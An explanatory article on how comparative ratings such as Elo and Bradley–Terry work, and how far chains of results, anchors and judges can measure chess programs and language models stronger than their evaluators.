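# Can Comparative Ratings Measure Ability Beyond the Evaluator's Own?

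## What a rating is and who decides each result

A comparative rating is a number fitted to results between competitors, each of the form "A beat B" or "A solved question B". Chess federations rate players this way, psychologists use nearly the same method to place test-takers and exam questions on a common scale, and AI researchers rank language models from people's votes between pairs of answers. The rating is an estimate of ability, which nobody can observe directly. It has meaning only relative to other ratings in the same rating pool, the set of competitors whose results link them to one another.

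How each result is decided starts to matter once the competitors are better than the people watching them. A chess arbiter who plays badly can still correctly record a grandmaster's win by checkmate. She sees that the losing king is under attack and has no legal escape, and she writes down 1–0, as a stronger arbiter would, though she may have understood none of the forty moves that led there. A reader who has to say which of two derivations of the same physics formula is better also ends by writing "A beat B". But if he cannot follow the mathematics, he will miss a dropped sign on the second page and judge by things he can see, such as the layout or an assured tone, so a stronger reader might have picked the other derivation.

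### Rules, answer keys and opinions

In chess the rules settle the result. Under *Article 5* of the laws of the International Chess Federation (FIDE), the player who checkmates the opponent's king wins, and a legal checkmating move "immediately ends the game". Anyone who knows how the pieces move can confirm a checkmate by trying the defender's replies one at a time. A game can also end when a player resigns or when the two agree a draw, and those endings rest on the players' own chess judgement. When a grandmaster resigns, the arbiter may be unable to see that the position is lost.

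The qualifications for arbiters fit this division of labour, since FIDE lists no minimum playing strength for its entry-level title. It requires thorough knowledge of the laws of chess, the pairing systems and the rating system, "absolute objectivity", a working language, some skill with computers and electronic clocks, a mark of at least 80% in an examination, and experience at tournaments.

The separation is not quite complete. According to the glossary of FIDE's *Laws of Chess* (2026), arbiters must use their judgement in about 39 places, and one guideline has them use it to decide the result itself. The guideline applies only to some games in which players gain no extra time with each move, and only if the organisers announced it beforehand. A player with less than two minutes left may then claim a draw on the ground that the opponent "cannot win by normal means". The arbiter must judge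 whether the opponent has a realistic chance of winning other than on the clock, which is hard for a weak player to do. An unsure arbiter is in much the same position as the physics reader, but may postpone the ruling and let play go on, so that further moves provide the evidence that the arbiter's own analysis could not.

In most written tests, a marker compares each response with an answer key. The marker needs no more ability in the subject than the arbiter needs in chess, and a short program can often do the job. The test still needs a competent evaluator, but that person does the work earlier, when setting the question. If the key has 7 where the right answer is 9, the marker will reject every correct answer.

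A judge is a person or AI model whose opinion decides which of two outputs is better, with no rule or stored answer to apply. Measurement from such opinions goes back to 1927. That year, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, the psychologist Louis Thurstone showed how to turn repeated choices between pairs of handwriting specimens or children's drawings into positions on a scale. The more consistently people prefer one specimen to another, the further apart the two are on the scale. To pool many people's choices, he assumed that the excellence they perceive in a specimen follows a bell curve. He thought this assumption was safe unless the group is "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features.

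In a companion paper, *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone wrote that there "can be no objective criterion" for the correctness of each choice, and that the percentages in his law are "merely proportions of similar judgments". The lack of an objective criterion matters little for handwriting, since excellence in handwriting may be nothing more than what readers find in it, but it matters more in physics, where a derivation can be wrong no matter how many readers prefer it.

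### From results to numbers

The standard way to turn results into ratings is the Bradley–Terry model. Each competitor gets a positive strength, γ, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of the two strengths together:

P(A beats B) = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B)

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a competitor of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 three times in four, or at odds of 3 to 1. Odds multiply from one pair to the next. If A has odds of 3 to 1 against B, and B has odds of 2 to 1 against C, then A has odds of 6 to 1 against C, even if A and C have never met. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty ways to derive the formula. One starts from this multiplication rule alone, and others start from sudden-death shoot-outs or a race to score the first goal.

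Most users work with logarithms of the strengths, because odds that multiply become distances that add. Bradley and Terry themselves advised reading differences between competitors on the logarithmic scale, in a passage that *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* reproduces. Chess players do the same in units of their own. They take the logarithm to base 10 and multiply it by 400, so that 400 points mean odds of ten to one. With d for A's rating minus B's, A's expected score is

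E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, so an expected score of 0.76 could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in a hundred games, or 52 wins and 48 draws.

FIDE does not in fact use this formula. In *Some comments on the Rating system*, an older page of its handbook, it describes the formula as a close approximation to its printed tables and adds that the tables are what count. The current tables, in the rating regulations of FIDE (2023), part company with the formula at large gaps:

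| Rating gap | Odds under the formula | Expected score, formula | Expected score, FIDE table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The tables differ because they are based on a bell curve. Arpad Elo, who designed the system, assumed that players' performances follow this curve. It has thinner tails than the formula above, so the favourite's expected score rises faster towards 1 as the rating gap grows.

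A statistician with a complete set of results would look for the player strengths that make those results most probable. Chess federations use a simpler rule. The Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae* gives the new rating as the old rating plus K times the difference between the actual and expected scores. A larger K makes ratings change faster. FIDE uses a K of 40 for newcomers, 20 for most players below 2400 and 10 for anyone who has reached 2400.

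Suppose a player with a rating of 1600 beats one with 1800, and K is 20 for both. The winner's d is −200, so the expected score was 0.24, and the actual score was 1. The difference, 0.76, times 20 is 15.2 points, so the winner's rating rises to 1615.2 and the loser's falls to 1784.8. A draw would have raised the weaker player's rating by 5.2 points, and a defeat would have lowered it by 4.8.

If 500 were added to every rating in the pool, the same game would be a 2100 player beating a 2300 player. The difference d would still be −200, the expected score would still be 0.24, and 15.2 points would still pass from the loser to the winner, provided FIDE's threshold of 2400 for the smaller K also rose by 500. The forecast for every pair of players would be unchanged, so no result could show which of the two lists is right. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues,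 2026) describes the model as "identifiable only up to an additive constant". The analyst has to choose the constant, for instance by giving one competitor the value zero. Thurstone had already noted in 1927 that the origin of his own scale was arbitrary.

The calculation also doesn't depend on how each result was decided. Once an analyst knows who met whom and how often, the competitors' win totals contain all the information in the data about their strengths. Hamilton and colleagues use this property as one of their starting points for deriving the model. Win totals don't record whether a checkmate, an answer key or a vote produced each win. Fang and colleagues describe how researchers fit the same model to language models, with each "game" a preference between two systems' responses to one prompt. A system that leads another by 200 points on such a list is expected to win about 76 of their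 next 100 comparisons by similar voters. The lead doesn't show whether its answers are also more often correct.

Several people found these formulas independently. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised what became the Bradley–Terry model to measure playing strength in chess tournaments, and published it in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (1929). The statistician Mark Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, calls that paper "far ahead of its time" and says the field was then mostly dormant for about 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the model in 1952, unaware of Zermelo's work. Elo, a physics teacher who chaired the United States Chess Federation's rating committee from 1959 to 1976, built the practical system that chess still uses and set it out in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978).

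### A question in place of an opponent

Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, published the corresponding model for tests in 1960. It gives each test-taker an ability, λ, and each item (a single question or task) a difficulty, δ:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−(λ − δ)))

This is the chess formula in different units, with the question's difficulty in place of the opponent's rating. In chess units, a test-taker rated 2000 has a 0.76 chance of solving a question rated 1800. Conversely, Hamilton and colleagues point out that playing an opponent is, in effect, taking a test whose difficulty equals the opponent's strength.

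A question can also serve as a match between two test-takers, which one wins by solving it when the other doesn't. Suppose Ann has odds of 3 to 1 of solving an item and Ben has even odds. Ann alone solves it with probability 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, and Ben alone with probability 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. When exactly one of them succeeds, it is Ann three times in four. On a much harder item that divides everybody's odds by ten, Ann's chance falls to 0.23 and Ben's to 0.09. Exactly one of them now succeeds on 28% of such items, down from 50%, but it is still Ann three times in four. The difficulty cancels out, leaving the Bradley–Terry formula for Ann against Ben.

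Two competitors who never meet can therefore be compared through a question they both answer, without anybody judging which of them reasons better. However, each question needs a right answer that somebody can recognise. As in the 500-point example, adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty leaves every chance of success unchanged.

### Order, distance and level

People read at least three claims into a rating. The weakest is that A is better than B, which is a claim about order. In chess, "better" means that A would score more than half the points against B, regardless of what spectators think. In a ranking based on votes, it means that these voters choose A's answers more often than B's. This is a claim about ability only to the extent that the voters can recognise ability.

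A claim about distance also puts a figure on the gap between two players. Since the figure stands for odds, future results can contradict it. If a player with a 200-point lead keeps scoring only 60%, something is wrong with the ratings or the model. The size of the gap also depends on the curve that the analyst chose. A player who scores 99% against an opponent is 798 points stronger by the formula and 677 points stronger by FIDE's table, a difference of 121 points, even though the games and the order of the players are the same. The curves almost coincide near 50%, so small gaps are much more trustworthy than large ones.

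Claims about level, meaning how far a competitor is above the best humans or below perfection, matter most for systems beyond human ability and are the hardest to support. Suppose three programs play only one another and end with ratings of 1000, 1200 and 1400. Ratings of 3000, 3200 and 3400 would fit their games equally well, so the games alone cannot establish whether the best program would beat a beginner or a world champion. Placing the programs relative to people requires either results that link the two groups or an anchor, which is a competitor or question whose value the analyst holds fixed as a reference for the others. Chess programs have ratings far above every human's, but that comparison is only as good as the games that link programs to humans. Measuring the distance to perfection also requires a position on the scale for flawless play, which games between fallible players do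 not provide.

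## How game ratings rise above the best human

No person understands chess well enough to tell from the moves which of the two best programs plays better. Ratings can still rank these programs, and place them far above every human, because the rules determine the result of each game and nobody has to judge the quality of play. Opponents of intermediate strength link people to the strongest programs. People play a program that usually beats them, that program plays a stronger one, and so on.

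### A ladder of three programs

Suppose a world champion is rated 2840, Magnus Carlsen's rating in *Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List* (2026). Program A scores 91% in a long series against players of this strength. The formula for expected scores converts that to a 400-point lead, so A's rating is 3240. Program B then scores 76% against A, and program C scores 76% against B.

| Games | Score of the stronger side | Odds | Lead | Its rating |
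|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against champions | 91% | 10 to 1 | 400 | 3240 |
| B against A | 76% | 3.16 to 1 | 200 | 3440 |
| C against B | 76% | 3.16 to 1 | 200 | 3640 |

C is rated 800 points above the champion without ever having played a human. Because odds multiply along the chain, C's odds against the champion are 10 × 3.16 × 3.16, or 100 to 1. Under the model, the champion would therefore score about one point in 100 games, from either one win or two draws. A match could refute that prediction. If the champion scored ten points in 100 games, the direct result would put the gap at 382 points, and something in the chain of ratings would have to be wrong.

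A simple program can act as the arbiter in games between programs such as B and C. Pohl (2026), who runs long test matches between chess programs, uses one that lets each game continue until checkmate or a draw under the rules, unless only five pieces are left. In that case, it stops the game and looks up the proven result in a table.

A's games against the human champions matter most, because B and C have played only programs. If A was lucky in those games and its rating is 100 points too high, B's and C's ratings will be too high by the same amount, and no number of further games among the three programs could reveal the error.

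Some links of this kind exist. In *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero*, the chess website Lichess describes a match on even terms between a grandmaster and an early version of Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source program. Tang won one game and drew six, for 4 points out of 44, so Leela scored 91%, the same as program A. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) used a longer chain. A deliberately limited version of Leela scored 59%, give or take 3 percentage points, against a limited version of Stockfish 13, another leading program, which is a lead of about 63 rating points. Somebody else had already related Stockfish 13 to human ratings, so the researchers deduced that their Leela played at around 3050. The uncertainty in the score comes to about 21 rating points, plus any error in the earlier benchmark.

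A full rating list fits all the ratings together, rather than step by step as in the example. CCRL (2026), a volunteer group that tests chess programs, computed one of its lists this way from 808,907 games among 562 programs. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) cites a condition that Ford proved in 1957. The most probable ratings are finite only if, however one divides the competitors into two groups, some member of each group has beaten a member of the other. If humans had never won or drawn a game against A, the best estimate of A's lead would be infinite, so A is useful as a link partly because it sometimes loses.

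### How precise a link is

Suppose the stronger player has a chance p of winning each of n independent games, with no draws. The share of games that the player wins will scatter around p with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). To turn this into rating points, one needs to know how fast the rating gap changes as the score changes. The gap is

d = 400 log₁₀(p/(1−p))

and its slope with respect to p is 400/ln 10 divided by p(1−p), or 173.7/(p(1−p)). Multiplying the slope by the standard error of the score gives

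SE = 173.7/√(n p(1−p))

For 400 games at 76%, p(1−p) is 0.182, and 400 times that is 73. The square root of 73 is about 8.5, so the standard error is about 20 points. Independent errors add as squares, so three such links in a row have a standard error of √3 × 20, or about 35 points. The ladder above does slightly worse. Its bottom link is at 91%, where 400 games leave an error of 30 points, and the error for the whole climb from the champion to C is then 42. (Draws scatter less than wins and losses do, so where they are common the formula overstates the error.)

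The quantity p(1−p) is the information about the gap in a single game. It is greatest when the players are equal and almost vanishes when one side nearly always wins:

| Rating gap | Favourite's score | Information per game | Games needed for an error of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 300 |
| 200 | 76% | 0.18 | 410 |
| 400 | 91% | 0.083 | 910 |
| 800 | 99% | 0.0098 | 7,700 |

A win that everybody expected changes a rating little. In a direct match of 100 games between C and the champion, the champion should score 1.7 points if the rating gap is 700, 1.0 if it is 800 and 0.6 if it is 900. One lucky draw is enough to make these gaps hard to distinguish. If there are no draws and the gap is 800, the champion has a 37% chance of losing all 100 games, in which case the match gives no finite estimate of the gap.

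A direct match of 1,200 games between C and the champion gives a standard error of 51 points. Dividing those games equally among the ladder's three links, 400 to each, reduces the error to 42, and only a third of the games involve human champions. Each link adds its own error, however, so a single program halfway between the champion and C would do better, with an error of 35 from the same 1,200 games. Intermediate opponents improve precision only when the direct match would be very lopsided. For gaps below about 580 points, a direct match is more precise than dividing the same games between two links through an opponent in the middle.

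Squared errors combine like electrical resistances. In *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019) proved that, once each pair has played enough games, the error in the estimates scales with the square root of the resistance of the network of comparisons. Han and colleagues extended this kind of result to large and very uneven networks. Their bound on the error for each pair of competitors has one term for the resistance between the two and another for how well connected the whole network is. Links in a chain act like resistors in series, so their squared errors add. A separate route between the same two competitors acts like a resistor in parallel, so it reduces the error. If three other programs formed a second, equally good and independent ladder from the champions to C, the error of 42 points would fall to 30.

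This arithmetic accounts only for random error. It assumes that the same scale holds all the way up, but in real pools the scale can drift over time or stretch along a chain of comparisons, and more games of the same kind do not correct that.

### Where the programs and the champion stand

Carlsen is still the top-rated human, 12 points ahead of both Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists his December rating as 2804, his lowest since November 2010, after he lost almost 20 points at an event in Budapest.

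For the programs there are several lists, and they disagree about the numbers. In late November 2026 Pohl had a development version of Stockfish on top with 3920, after it scored 52.2% in 3,000 games against the official release, Stockfish 19, at 3905. The margin on the new version's rating was 9 points either way. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, put a program called Reckless first at 4101, on a list for Fischer random chess, in which the pieces on the back row start in shuffled order. Stockfish 18 appears on all three of the lists below:

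| List | Stockfish 18 | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pohl, 27 November 2026 | 3875 | 3920 (development version of Stockfish) |
| CCRL Fischer random, 5 September 2026 | 4093 | 4101 (Reckless 0.9.0) |
| CCRL Chess324, another variant with rearranged pieces, 5 September 2026 | 3829 | 3829 (Stockfish 18) |

The same program's rating differs by 264 points between lists, although the printed margins are all below 10. The margins describe uncertainty within a pool, and these pools share no games. Their opponents, starting positions and time limits also differ. In *Real engine ELO*, De Billoëz (2026) pointed out a similar discrepancy on a computer-chess forum. Stockfish 17.1 was rated almost 3800 in blitz, where each side has only a few minutes, and 3600 in slower games, so De Billoëz thought at least one figure was surely wrong. Another tester, John Kominek, replied that the lists were "two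 unconnected pools of players", each accurately showing how its own members performed relative to one another. Games across the two lists would connect them, but the testers had shown no interest in playing any.

Carlsen's 2804 cannot validly be subtracted from Stockfish 19's 3905 to give the program odds of more than 500 to 1. Pohl fixed Stockfish 19 at 3905 and calls the units "Celo", for computer Elo, arguing that programs have had no human or "realistic" Elo numbers since they became superhuman. Kominek thought a new calibration against people would be welcome but would need a sponsor with prize money. Computer Chess Index (2026) is trying a cheaper way to link the ratings by entering some programs on Lichess, where people also play, but warns that the resulting scales "are not directly comparable".

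The programs are undoubtedly stronger than the best humans, but the size of their lead in rating points is much less certain, and the lists above are not enough to determine it.

### Games without a rook

Chess players have long evened out lopsided matches by having the stronger player start without one of the pieces. In the nineteenth century, they also used these handicaps as a rating system, calling an amateur who needed a rook's head start against a master a "rook player". Against programs, a handicap brings the human's score back into the range where each game gives useful information, and the rules still determine who won.

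The most careful recent test took place on 29 November 2025, when 19 strong players met at a chess club in Jerusalem to play Leela online. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, 31 of the 38 games were at rook odds, with Leela playing White without its a1 rook. Leela won 18 of these, drew 8 and lost 5, scoring 22 points out of 31, or 71%. That score corresponds to a rating lead of 155 points over the opponents, whose average FIDE rating was 2166. Leela's performance rating, the rating that this result would match, was therefore 2321, above the 2300 required for the FIDE Master title. There was prize money for wins and draws, and playing in one room made it hard to get computer help.

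With only 31 games, the formula gives a standard error of 69 points, or about 57 after allowing for draws, so the true figure could easily be 2220 or 2420. The human players' ratings add more doubt, because 12 of the 17 who played at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their ratings rise. If the field was really 100 points stronger than its ratings, Leela's performance rating was 2421.

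The time limits favoured the humans, who had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. Leela played at blitz speed, with up to a dozen games at once on a single graphics card. But it used a neural network specially trained for games at piece odds, not the one it uses for ordinary chess. The account comes from Leela's project, whose members chose the settings and have an interest in the result, though they published links to the games.

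Leela did better against stronger opponents. In 17 games against titled players, its performance rating was 2417. With so few games that could be luck, but the project says the pattern is normal for its handicap programs. Leela plays as though its opponent were good enough to score 50% at the given odds, so when the opening goes badly it often allows a draw by repetition, which weaker players take while stronger ones play on. If this explanation is right, a single number does not fully describe Leela's strength even at one fixed handicap, because the result depends on the opponent.

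Leela's performance rating depends even more on the time limit. At 3 minutes each plus 2 seconds per move, Leela without a rook scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses against grandmasters from the world's top 50, whose average rating was 2714. That is a performance rating of 2909, almost 600 points above the one in Jerusalem. According to Leela Chess Zero, the standard estimate is that human play differs by around 500 points between these two speeds, so handicap games seem to widen the gap. A knight-odds match against the grandmaster Awonder Liang shows the same dependence on a smaller scale. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), published by Leela Chess Zero, reports that Liang drew four games and lost six at 3 minutes plus 2 seconds. In the four games at other speeds, he won one and drew three.

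Nakamura, now one of the two players just behind Carlsen, lost blitz matches to Leela at both handicaps in 2025, by 14–2 at knight odds and by 9½–4½ at rook odds. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the handicap project, took this as a sign that the gap between rook and knight handicaps is smaller than many had thought (*Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, 2025). There were too few games to tell how large the gap is. Leela's rating lead fell by 208 points, from 338 at knight odds to 130 at rook odds, but the standard error of that difference is about 165. Leela also had faster hardware in the rook match.

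With several hours for each game, the best humans would probably still beat Leela at knight odds. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that, at that speed, Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2600 at knight odds and about 2400 at rook odds, which would make Carlsen the favourite in either. A month before the Jerusalem event, its organiser, Uri Blass, wrote that Leela would lose to top humans at classical speed "even with knight odds" (Blass, 2025).

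A performance rating also depends on the scale of the human ratings used to calculate it. In a public challenge in March 2026, Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight, and masters and grandmasters played more than 400 blitz games against it at 3 minutes plus 1 second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong had a winning score, 20 to 14. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) gives four performance ratings for the same games: 2582 using the players' FIDE blitz ratings, 2614 using their FIDE classical ratings, 2860 using their Lichess blitz ratings and 3036 using their Chess.com blitz ratings.

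A handicap match can place a particular system on a particular human rating scale, under stated conditions. The 31 games in Jerusalem give as much information about the rating gap as roughly 650 even games would between players 800 points apart. They also give a rough lower limit on the program's strength without the handicap, since it is unlikely to play worse when it starts with both rooks.

Odds games do not give a program's full-strength rating in ordinary chess. One reason is that playing well from a lost position is partly a separate skill. *Search-contempt* (2025), which describes a search method for Leela's handicap versions, reports that the strongest programs in normal chess are weaker at odds. Searching more positions helps the handicap versions only up to about 10,000 positions per move at rook odds and 800 at queen odds. Beyond that, they start to play like a normal top program,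 and their results get worse. The new search method added about 150 rating points against humans online. Kaufman disagrees with players who attribute such gains to tricks that work only on people. A side that is behind should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, and in the project's tests the handicap versions also did much better than normal programs against bots trained on human games.

The other reason is that nobody knows what a rook is worth in rating points at this level. Its value must grow with the strength of the players, because beginners often fail to win with an extra rook, while it would decide every game between two perfect players. The 31 games fit equally well whether the rook was worth 1,000 points in Jerusalem or 1,500, but Leela with all its pieces would have been about 3320 on the FIDE scale in the first case and about 3820 in the second.

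## Anchors, stretched scales and cycles in long chains of comparison

A rating at the end of a long chain can mislead even when every result along the chain is correct. The level of the whole list may depend on a few old games against people, or a rating point may mean a smaller advantage against one kind of opponent than against another. Competitors may also beat one another in a circle, and then no list that gives each a single number can describe their results.

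### Where the level comes from

Game results determine only the differences between ratings, so whoever compiles a rating list has to set its overall level another way. Wise (2021), in *Elo Ratings for Large Tournaments of Software Agents in Asymmetric Games*, notes that chess does this by convention, starting beginners at 1000. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) had a better anchor for the board game Hex, a program called MoHex that plays perfectly on boards of up to 9 × 9 cells. The study fixed MoHex's rating at zero and measured every other program relative to it. Nobody has a perfect chess player, so compilers of computer chess lists have used human ratings to set the level.

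The Swedish computer chess association, SSDF, did so from 1984. It mostly tested programs against one another, and used tournament games against Swedish players to set the level. The list kept coming out too high. The Chessprogramming wiki records these corrections:

| Year | Points taken off every rating |
|---|---|
| 1985 | 49, then another 23 |
| 1986 | 17 to 22 |
| 1987 | 3 |
| 1988 | 18 |
| 1989 | 70 |
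| 2000 | 100 |

Together they total about 280 points. Before the last one, the level had not changed since 1991 and was based on 337 games played from 1987 to 1991. In *Chess Tiger*, a December 1999 post on a computer chess forum, Laight (1999) asked whether the program of that name could really merit its 2696 rating on the Swedish list, when only 11 people had a higher international rating. He was inclined to believe it, because SSDF had written that its ratings were close to what the programs would earn against Swedish human players. Robert Hyatt replied that if monkeys played chess only against other monkeys, some could easily have ratings over 2800.

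Eight months later SSDF cut every rating by 100 points. SSDF's chairman, Thoralf Karlsson, explained that the best programs were doing worse against people than the list implied (quoted in Sonas, 2003, *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*). He suggested that Swedish and international ratings might differ, that people might have learned how to play against computers, or that games among computers might spread the ratings out, but he did not know which of these was the cause. The new level came from about 100 games that programs had played against humans between 1997 and 2000. By the earlier formula for precision, 100 games at an even score give a standard error of about 35 points, so the right correction could easily have been 60 or 140.

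The skill of the human players at one end of the chain also changes. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) covers 3.9 million slow tournament games from 2015 to 2023. In September 2020, a much improved version of Stockfish became freely available for players to prepare with. If all players improve by the same amount, the differences between them stay the same and their ratings don't change. The median rating in the sample fell slightly, from 1951 before the pandemic to 1928 after it.

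Chess has draws, however, and they become more common as players get stronger. The share of drawn games rose from 24% to 28%, and it rose by about as much when the same two people met again with the same colours. Ben-Moshe and Genesove matched each rating after the pandemic to the rating at which players had drawn equally often before it. A rating of 2000 after the pandemic corresponded to 2144 before it, and 1700 corresponded to 1906. They fitted this conversion only to draws, but it also accounts for over 90% of the change in how often White and Black each won. They could not observe who used the new program or how, and a new preference for peaceful games would also produce more draws. Still, a rise in skill is a plausible explanation. In Go, where almost no game is drawn, the same improvement could have happened without affecting the results.

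If the conversion is right, a program frozen in 2019 that evenly matched players rated 2000 would have matched players rated only about 1820 by 2023, a drop of 180 points with no change in its play. FIDE has since changed the human scale deliberately as well. In March 2024, according to notes from the University at Buffalo, it adopted a proposal by Sonas to map ratings between 1000 and 2000 onto the range from 1400 to 2000, so a player's rating of 1700 became 1820. Anyone who calibrates a program on human games therefore has to state which year's human ratings they used.

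### A common opponent for 22 language models

In some AI benchmarks, the anchor is also the only model that an AI judge compares the others with, because comparing every pair is expensive. The benchmark's designers often pick a very strong model as the anchor, or a weak one as a baseline.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how much the choice of anchor matters. They used answers from 22 language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, to the 750 prompts of the Arena-Hard-v2.0 benchmark. Five AI judges each compared all 231 pairs of models on every prompt, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. The researchers then took each model in turn as the anchor, ranked the models using only the comparisons with that anchor, and checked the ranking against the one from all pairs.

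They measured agreement by Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, three of the anchors did as follows:

| Anchor | Its place among the 22 | τ with the full ranking | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | middle | 0.957 | 5 of 231 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | near the bottom | 0.827 | 20 of 231 |
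| o3 | top | 0.818 | 21 of 231 |

A poor anchor also reduced agreement with a ranking from human votes. τ was 0.18 to 0.31 lower with the worst anchor than with the best, depending on the judge. Replacing the best judge with the worst lowered τ by 0.18 when all pairs were compared, yet benchmark designers usually choose the judge more carefully than the anchor.

A very strong anchor does badly because it nearly always wins. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3's answer beat those of all the other models, so those prompts can't help rank the others. Suppose two models each beat the anchor with probability p, independently. The chance that exactly one of them wins is 2p(1−p), which is 50% when p is 0.5 but only 18% when p is 0.9 or 0.1. Lopsided chess matches were uninformative because of the same p(1−p) factor. The experiment's percentages differ a little because the judges could also declare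 ties and distinguish clear wins from slight ones. Averaged over all pairs of models, 61% of the prompts separated the two when o3 Mini was the anchor, compared with 45% when o3 was.

Even with the most informative anchor, the benchmark's 750 prompts are too few to detect a small preference between two models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated that detecting a 55–45 preference takes 617 prompts that separate the two models, which means 1,012 prompts in total with that anchor and 1,372 with o3.

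A good anchor recovers the judge's full ranking with fewer comparisons, but it doesn't make that ranking right. The judges' full rankings had a τ of only 0.33 to 0.51 with the human one. An anchor also has to be about as good as the models to separate them well, so a benchmark needs a stronger anchor every time the field improves, but changing the anchor can shift the level of the ratings. A benchmark can separate the models well and hold the level steady only if somebody compares the old anchor with the new one, as SSDF did when it bought faster test computers and played them against the old ones.

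### What a point is worth

Taking 100 points off every rating works only if every rating is too high by the same amount. In *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, Tomic (2000) argued that the Swedish list was too high at the top and too low at the bottom because it magnified the differences between programs. The programs all relied on much the same strengths, such as short-range tactics and tuned opening books.

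Sonas gave an example of how this happens. A program that searches 17 moves deep finds everything that a rival searching 15 or 16 moves deep can find, and a little more, so it wins a great many of their games. The extra depth matters less against a human, who was never looking that far ahead. In the three years or so after the correction of 2000, the best programs gained about 200 points on the Swedish list, but their performance rating against humans was only 62 points higher in 2001–2003 than in 1998–2000. Sonas concluded that the contest between programs and grandmasters was not over. The programs have since won it, but the mismatch between the two units remains.

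Computer Chess Index has put a number on it. A straight line through the project's ratings from matches between programs (CCI) and its bots' ratings on Lichess gives

Lichess rating ≈ CCI rating / 1.8225 + 987

A lead of 400 CCI points between two programs means odds of ten to one and a score of 91%. Dividing 400 by 1.8225 gives about 219 points on Lichess. If those points convert to odds in the usual way, the odds are 3.5 to 1 and the score is 78%. According to Kaufman (2021), in *Lichess Blitz rating to FIDE rating*, Lichess blitz ratings are also spread more widely than FIDE ratings, by roughly 6 to 5. That would reduce the lead to about 183 points and the score to 74%.

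The project has not adopted its own formula. It describes the data as consistent enough for a mapping, but sees "several indications" that call for caution and is still collecting evidence. Some of the reasons for caution are visible in its table of bots, where the same program appears at several strengths:

| Two bots running the same program | CCI gap | Lichess bullet gap | Lichess blitz gap | 400 CCI points would be worth |
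|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 18, weak and medium | 1,656 | 831 | 943 | 201 or 228 |
| Stockfish 18, medium and strong | 499 | 396 | 353 | 317 or 283 |
| Reckless 0.9.0, the two strongest | 214 | −7 | 150 | −13 or 280 |

The last column gives the value in bullet, then in blitz, which is slower. The two versions of Reckless are level in Lichess bullet but more than 200 points apart on the other scale. The formula predicts a Lichess rating of 987 for a bot that moves at random, but its actual ratings are 662 in bullet and 446 in blitz. So 219 is a rough average for a 400-point gap, and the true figure depends on the programs, their strength and the speed of play. Even the converted number does not purely measure strength against people, because Lichess bots can also play other bots.

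A rating scale can stretch even when all the players are programs. In the forum discussion that De Billoëz began, John Kominek described an experiment with several versions of Stockfish. Up to about 262,000 positions searched per move, all the versions played one another. Beyond that, each version played only against itself with a different search budget, in a chain of eleven doublings. At the end of the chain, the old versions 10 and 11 had ratings above 4000, while versions 12 to 15.1 were levelling off at around 3600. Kominek had no doubt that version 15.1 would crush version 10 in a direct match. The old versions were better at beating weaker copies of themselves, and each doubling added that advantage to their rating.

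Kominek did have direct games between the two oldest versions. The chain put version 10 ahead of version 11, but version 11 won their match at the largest search budget by 123 wins to 50, with 475 draws. He advises continuing to play games across the chain, because otherwise errors can "dwarf the error bar estimates".

### Three equal ratings that predict nothing

A stretched scale usually still puts the competitors in the right order, but cycles make even the order unreliable. Suppose three players, Rock, Paper and Scissors, always make the move they are named after, and each pair plays 400 games. Paper beats Rock 400–0, Scissors beats Paper 400–0 and Rock beats Scissors 400–0.

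The Bradley–Terry model uses only the win totals, and each player has won 400 games out of 800, so its best estimate is that all three are equally strong, with a 50% chance in every pairing. In reality, the outcome of every pairing is certain. More games would only shrink the margins of error, which for 400 games per pair would be a misleadingly small 14 points on each difference.

If a second Rock, identical to the first, joins and draws its games with the original, Paper scores 2 points against its three opponents, each Rock 1½ and Scissors 1. To match these totals, the model puts Paper 92 points above the Rocks and Scissors 92 points below them. This makes Paper the favourite against Scissors by 183 points, with an expected score of 74%, even though it still loses every game to Scissors. The ratings changed because a second opponent of the same kind was added, although nobody plays differently.

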